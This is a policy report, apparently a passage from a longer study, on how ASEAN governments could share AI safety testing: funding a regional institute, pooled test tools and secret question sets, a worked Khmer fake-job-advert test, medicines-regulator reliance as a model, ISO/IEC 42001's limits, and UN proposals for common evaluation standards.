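China (including Hong Kong), Japan and South Korea supply 80 per cent of the lending arrangement and a broadly similar share of AMRO's budget. The smaller ASEAN countries therefore get a well-staffed office for very little money, but they have less say over who runs it, since every director so far has come from China or Japan.

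The same split would cut ASEAN's share of a $4 million testing institute to $800,000, but it would also make China one of the largest funders of a body that tests Chinese models. American developers would then be unlikely to show it unreleased models. American funding would create the same problem with Chinese developers. An economic research office can accept money from the countries it studies because they all take part in it and watch one another. A testing institute would do better to refuse core funding from China and the United States, whose companies dominate the market, even if that meant a smaller staff.

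AMRO also has a source of demand that a testing institute would lack, because countries that may have to lend to a neighbour want an honest account of its finances. This gives them a reason to protect the people who write it. AMRO initially showed its country reports only to governments, but it now publishes many of them. Governments don't base loans on AI test results, so a testing institute's members would have to create the demand, for example by agreeing to consult its results before they buy a system.

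The network is likely to end up more like the ASEAN Regional CERT, a computer emergency response team that helps members exchange warnings about cyberattacks and hold joint exercises. According to the January statement, all members and the ASEAN Secretariat have used its information-sharing platform since May 2025. Singapore offered in 2024 to host the team and pay up to about $10 million over ten years, which avoided an argument about how to split the cost.

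Governments dislike admitting that someone has broken into their systems, so their willingness to join the CERT suggests that they could also share warnings about AI failures. If Malaysian testers found that a shopping agent sent customers' passwords to strangers, they could warn Thailand the same day. But the CERT mostly passes on what national teams have found. A country with no AI testers could read the warnings on a similar platform but could not contribute its own.

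### Eleven governments and many helpers

ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so critics can fairly doubt that it would tolerate an outspoken institute. Its members do sometimes agree, however, and Kao reported in July that they had finished negotiating a legally binding digital trade agreement covering the whole region. But a trade agreement offers something to every member, while a critical test report may only embarrass one of them. Members are more likely to agree on general rules, before anyone knows whom the first report will embarrass, than on each report in turn.

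Chua and colleagues also note that some countries are far more mature in AI safety than others. They call for regional coordination but support rules that fit local conditions. Malaysia wants all members to benefit from the network whatever their stage of development. But if Singapore designs the tests and Malaysia runs the office, Laos could end up translating prompts, much as Kenya did in the joint exercises. Letting each member lead a test in its own language would prevent the worst of this imbalance.

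Outside powers are making offers of their own. Most of those in the table come from the ministers' January statement.

| Partner | Offer or agreed cooperation |
|---|---|
| China | An AI industry innovation centre, a digital academy, and a digital cooperation plan for 2026 to 2030 |
| United States | A 2026 work plan covering AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing and online scams |
| Japan | Cooperation on AI testing and evaluation methods, and a new partnership on AI safety and security |
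| South Korea | Projects on AI skills and infrastructure, with hopes of more work on AI safety |
| European Union | Exchanges on AI governance and digital standards |
| India | Training, and a fund for digital cooperation |
| Russia | Work on AI and online government services |
| Australia | A digital cooperation package, announced in November |
| World Bank | Work with the AI working group and the new network |

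Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced Japan's new partnership at a summit with ASEAN on 17 November, according to *ASEAN* (2026) by Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet. The partnership and the January agreement make Japan the most obvious partner for a testing programme. Japan's institute has also checked an automated judge answer by answer, a skill that most of ASEAN lacks.

Some helpers also have other aims. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that Australia wants to promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China. In Shanghai, Kao called for closer coordination with China on standards and safety norms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also argued for practical cooperation on AI at the November summit with China, according to CNA's *Practical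 cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China* (2026).

ASEAN has long accepted help from rival donors at the same time, and competition between them can improve the offers. The danger for a small institute is practical rather than sinister. Three sets of training courses, each with its own test methods and reporting forms, could take up most of its staff's year. A donor might also pay generously for tests of a rival's models but show no interest in testing models from its own country. The institute could accept money for training or for work in a named language while refusing to let any donor choose which models it tested or see results early.

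The strongest argument for pooling is cost. Eleven separate teams of ten evaluators, at roughly $815,000 per team, would cost about $9 million a year, more than twice as much as the regional institute. The region would save money by paying for engineering, machines and contracts only once, but it would still need Khmer speakers to review answers in Khmer. A regional institute would therefore supplement national testers such as Malaysia's MY-AISafe. A country that closed its own team to save money would soon have nobody who could explain the results to its ministers.

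Developers would also not want to lose a market of 700 million people. ASEAN has more people than the European Union, but its economy is only about a fifth of the size, so it has less bargaining power than its population suggests. The institute would not control that market, because each government would still decide whether to block or buy a product. But it could give several governments a common set of facts on which they might act at once. Indonesia and Malaysia got xAI to act on Grok without a regional body, but shared evidence would matter more for a less visible fault, such as bad medical advice in Malay.

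Developers might welcome dealing with one counterpart. A company with only a few people responsible for government testing could negotiate one confidentiality agreement before every release, but not eleven. This benefit to the company is a better basis for an agreement than an appeal to fairness. But a single counterpart is easier to pressure. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw access from the whole region at once, so national teams should keep their own accounts.

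### Singapore's year as chair

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 under the theme "deeper integration, wider partnerships". Its announced plans are mostly about using AI. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes an effort to share AI tools among the region's firms, make it easier to move data across borders and continue the Philippines' work with small businesses. At the Manila summit, Wong emphasised a single market.

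Elsewhere Singapore has been more ambitious about testing. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need common AI rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). ASEAN would be a natural place to try this on a small scale. Singapore has the region's only testing institute that publishes results, and it would find it hard to persuade the world to accept an institution that its own neighbours had not tried.

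The network would not need all eleven ASEAN members at the start. ASEAN's Charter lets some members carry out economic commitments without the others if everyone agrees to the arrangement, and this should be easier still in a voluntary network. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam could each lend two testers to the secretariat for two years and publish a joint test of a widely used chatbot under rules agreed beforehand. Eight testers at $40 an hour would cost $640,000 a year, which the four governments could pay as ordinary salaries without waiting for a regional budget.

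The digital ministers meet next in Bandar Seri Begawan in January 2027. A secretariat budget with even two or three technical posts would be a better sign of progress than another declaration.

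## Shared test facilities and recognition of others' results

Southeast Asian governments can share the work of testing without waiting for a regional institute. Every test needs software, questions, machines, access to a model and a place to keep the results, and two or three countries could pool any of these. To answer some questions about a model, they could accept the results of a test someone else has run instead of running their own.

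### What countries could hold in common

Software is the easiest part of a test facility to share, because good tools are free. In May 2024 Britain's AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of questions, a solver (the instructions or agent program that gets the model to answer) and a scorer. The software sends the questions to whichever model the tester chooses and logs every message, so a team in Manila could run a test file from London on the day it arrived. For agentic tests, Inspect can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's computers.

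Inspect suits people who write code. Singapore's Project Moonshot, which IMDA released in the same month, also has a web interface for people who don't. It pairs a dataset with a scoring method as a "recipe", and lets red teamers send one attack to several models at once. AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022, combines a checklist of a company's practices with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The tests were originally meant for models that classify or predict rather than generate text. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could use AI Verify to check a credit-scoring model. It has no pass mark, and companies normally run it on their own systems.

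Test questions are harder to share, because public ones leak into training data. A group of countries could share a secret set. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the official prompts of its safety benchmark AILuminate hidden and lets developers practise on others. The countries would have to decide who may read the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a high score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but outsiders could not check whether it kept to the agreement. A regional group could bar funders and developers from seeing its questions, and let each country's staff read only those in their own languages.

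Keeping a test set secret can also hide its flaws, so at least one outside reviewer should be able to read all of it. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that people from the global majority often made up less than 5 per cent of benchmarks once regarded as gold standards, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*.

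The European supercomputer LUMI, hosted in Finland, is a good precedent for pooled computing. Half of its time goes to a programme for users across Europe, and the countries in its consortium divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends similar "compute coalitions". Both proposals are about access to computing in general, so testers would need a reserved share.

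A collective access agreement would be a contract under which a developer gives testers from several countries access to its models. Besides the terms a single country would want, it should specify how much notice the developer must give before retiring a version. Each country should sign separately, so that a dispute with one does not end access for the rest. A developer might offer ordinary API credits to everyone but restrict versions with reduced safeguards to named people at one or two institutes. The other countries could accept this restriction if those people were required to run tests for them.

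A register of results would probably be the cheapest thing to set up. Each entry would give the exact model version, the date, settings, language, number of questions and the judge's error rate. Testers would create the entry before running a test, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that anyone could see if the result was never published. An official in Vientiane could then quickly check whether anyone had tested a model in Lao.

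### A Khmer test from request to result

Suppose six countries run a facility in Kuala Lumpur, and Cambodia asks it to test a new closed model. Cambodia's employment agency may offer the model to employers for writing job adverts, and wants to know how often the model would write a fake advert in Khmer. Criminal gangs in the region use fake job offers to lure people to guarded compounds, then force them to run online scams.

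Members' requests for tests at a shared facility would join a queue. If Malaysia owns the building and employs the engineers, it may favour its own requests by always treating them as urgent. The facility will be short of engineers, especially in the week when a new model comes out and every member wants it tested. Computing time is unlikely to be short, since a closed model runs on its developer's machines. If the staff can set up one new test a week, the facility could guarantee each of six members four slots a year. That would fill 24 weeks and leave about half the year for joint work and emergencies. Publishing the queue, with a written reason whenever someone jumps it, would make favouritism harder to hide.

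Next, Cambodian writers produce 400 prompts, and the facility splits them at random into two halves. It uses one half now and locks the other away. Testing a closed model reveals the prompts to its developer, and the split lets the facility check whether this has made them unreliable as a test. Suppose the model's next version writes fake adverts for 5 per cent of the used prompts and 15 per cent of the locked ones. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. The developer may have trained on the used prompts deliberately, or they may have leaked some other way, but in either case the facility should stop relying on them.

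The engineers run each of the 200 prompts five times and count a prompt as a failure if any of the five answers contains a usable fake advert. An automated judge scores the answers, and Khmer speakers check a sample large enough to measure the judge's errors. If the model fails on 24 prompts, its failure rate is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 17 per cent. The developer has two weeks to point out mistakes before the facility publishes the results.

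The developer may update the model during those two weeks, so the published figure could describe a version no longer on sale. The register should mark such results as out of date, and the facility could run a smaller check every month. A check using 100 prompts would detect a rise in the failure rate from 12 to 27 per cent but could easily miss a rise to 17 per cent.

Cambodia also has to decide whether to believe the number. If nobody in Phnom Penh can rerun the test, the government depends on Kuala Lumpur much as it once did on the developer. The facility could reduce this dependence by giving Cambodia the test files, the logs and its own account, and by having a Cambodian staff member repeat part of the run before publication. Repeating the whole test would probably cost less than $200 in model fees. Staff could also train in Kuala Lumpur, which is easier for them to reach than Geneva.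 At the July meeting in Geneva, a speaker from an Indian research centre replaced a colleague who could not get a visa in time.

### How medicines regulators use each other's work

Many countries lack the resources to examine every new medicine from scratch. The World Health Organization distinguishes two ways of using another regulator's work. Under *reliance*, a regulator gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under *recognition*, it accepts the foreign regulator's decision.

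Singapore's regulator aims to complete a full evaluation of a new medicine in 270 working days. The target falls to 60 if at least two of the foreign agencies it trusts have approved the product and the company supplies an unredacted assessment report. ASEAN countries also assess some medicines jointly. A company submits the same application to several national agencies, using the region's common format. One agency leads, the others share the review, and they write one report and one list of questions. Each country then decides whether to allow the medicine.

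Under a 2009 agreement, ASEAN members also accept one another's inspections of medicine factories if a panel of experts has found the inspecting agency competent. This is much closer to recognition, and it works partly because members agreed beforehand on how to inspect a factory.

Accepting foreign decisions can spread a mistake. In 1960 and 1961 the American regulator withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain, because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, considered the safety evidence inadequate. A regulator that automatically followed West Germany would have approved the drug, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Testing methods are much less settled for AI than for medicine, so reliance, in which a regulator uses foreign assessments but makes its own decision, is a better model for AI than automatic recognition.

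### What would have to hold for AI

The foreign test must cover a comparable product. Medicines regulators check that a pill has the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process as the one in the foreign report. For an AI system, the equivalents are the model version, effort setting, standing instructions, filters and connected tools. Because Fable 5.1 behaved so differently on claude.ai and through the API, a British test of the consumer chatbot would be weak evidence of how a counselling app in Jakarta behaves. A British finding that the model can write working attack software would transfer much better, as long as the underlying model was the same.

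Medicines regulators also require companies to report important changes to an approved product. A government that relies on a foreign test of an AI system needs its supplier to do the same, or it will not know when the test results no longer apply.

A government that relies on these methods must be able to see them. An official needs the settings, a sample of the prompts, the number of failures and the judge's accuracy in each language. The reports from NAAIMES's later joint exercises include much of this but omit the models' names. Institutes could share the names confidentially, as medicines regulators do with company data. Southeast Asian governments could ask for this even without joining the network.

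Finally, each country has to test what the foreign test left out. ASEAN's rules for medicines are an example. European regulators usually want evidence that a medicine stays stable at 25°C and 60 per cent humidity, while ASEAN asks for tests at 30°C and 75 per cent because medicines may spoil sooner in a hotter, more humid climate. The company adds this study without repeating its clinical trials. For a chatbot, Vietnam could accept a foreign test of the model's hacking ability and add its own tests of medical advice in Vietnamese, local scams and the filters on the version it plans to buy.

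Governments also need a way to decide whose tests to trust. The World Health Organization grades medicines regulators on a four-level scale, and Singapore's has reached the top level. No comparable grading exists for AI safety institutes. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, could fill part of the gap. Accreditors check whether a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests, and accreditation bodies around the world accept one another's judgements. Accreditation would work well for tests with fixed questions and a known scoring rule, but less well for red teaming, because a good attacker changes the method as the model responds.

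### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not settle the question

A supplier may offer a different certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, document how it tests its systems and correct problems. An auditor checks whether it does these things.

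The standard sets no limit on dangerous answers and does not require the auditor to test a chatbot independently. A company that defined its own criteria, tested only in English and recorded its reasons might well be certified if its procedures were otherwise in order. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and its system card for Fable 5.1 still contained no Indonesian safety results. This does not breach the standard, because companies may choose which languages to test.

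A certificate may also cover only one division or service, and not the product being offered. It usually lasts three years, with annual checks, while a developer may replace a model within months. The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a certified supplier should have someone responsible for incidents and records that the buyer can request. The health ministry in Kuala Lumpur could ask for both the certificate and a test of the system in Malay, but it should not accept the certificate in place of the test.

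Even companies that want to follow several sets of rules have trouble translating between them. At the UN meeting, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said that "transparency" in one ISO standard means that a company can explain how its model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means supplying logs and other evidence. Infosys tried using an AI model to match such requirements and found it much harder than expected. A government that accepts a foreign certificate because it uses the same terms as its own rules could therefore approve a system that has met quite different requirements.

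### Proposals at the United Nations

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In his opening speech, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods to evaluate the risks of frontier systems (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). The next day, Latvia asked for open benchmarks that reflect different languages. Pakistan argued that a country cannot trust what it cannot assess, and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise.

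Costa Rica had the most practical plan, which it called "minimal viable interoperability". Before the next dialogue, countries would agree on terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, incident reports that others can use, and multilingual test methods. They would also begin work on mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. Agreeing on terms first is the right order, because a government cannot sensibly accept a foreign test before it knows what the tester meant by "high-risk". Chatham House supports the plan and argues that common test methods would spare developers in poorer countries from paying for certification several times.

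Part of this work has begun. A Japanese adviser told the meeting that Japan was working mainly with Singapore to compare the Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for advanced AI, with ASEAN's framework. The adviser said they had found far more overlaps than gaps.

The dialogue did not adopt a testing standard. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN Innovation Network's short account of the co-chairs' conclusions, mentions "inclusive and interoperable approaches" but no test method or deadline.

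Singapore made a more ambitious proposal at the General Assembly in September, when its foreign minister, Balakrishnan, said countries should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" and called for rigorous testing before deployment. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he gave the UN's telecoms and nuclear agencies as examples for a possible new standards institution. Two days earlier, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had made a more modest proposal. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that he wanted countries to measure dangerous abilities more consistently and agree on which results should trigger extra safeguards, while keeping their own regulations.

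A framework convention usually sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Governments adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992, but the first binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. A convention on AI could be quicker, but it is unlikely to give Cambodia a usable test standard soon.

| Proposal | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
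|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica's shared terms, documents and test methods, leading to mutual recognition | July 2026 | Proposal, with the 2027 dialogue as its target |
| Singapore's framework convention and possible standards body | September 2026 | Idea for governments to explore |
| Binding government oversight of frontier models, led by Finland and Norway | September 2026 | Declaration signed by over 20 countries, including Singapore, and the EU |
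| Guterres's framework for managing AI risks | November 2026 deadline request | Call for governments to agree on one within a year |
| F.748.44, a benchmarking standard from the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU | March 2025 | Adopted and voluntary, with a testing system in development |

The United States is the main obstacle to the larger plans. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Guterres has kept trying, and suggested agreeing on a testing regime as one possible starting point, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He repeated the call for common evaluation methods at the Security Council on 24 November, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

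The ITU's standard is further along, but a state-backed Chinese academy is leading the effort to turn it into a shared testing system. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Southeast Asian countries can join the ITU's work as member states, and they would be wise to do so while its methods are still open to change, because once the system is finished they can only choose whether to use it. By joining early, they could insist on tests in their own languages and on the right to run the system themselves.

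Southeast Asian countries could start sharing test results without the agreement of the United States or China. Before the next UN dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, Singapore and Malaysia could run the same Malay test on one chatbot, exchange their logs and publish the result in a common format. Brunei, where Malay is the official language, could then decide whether to accept the result and explain what it still had to test itself.
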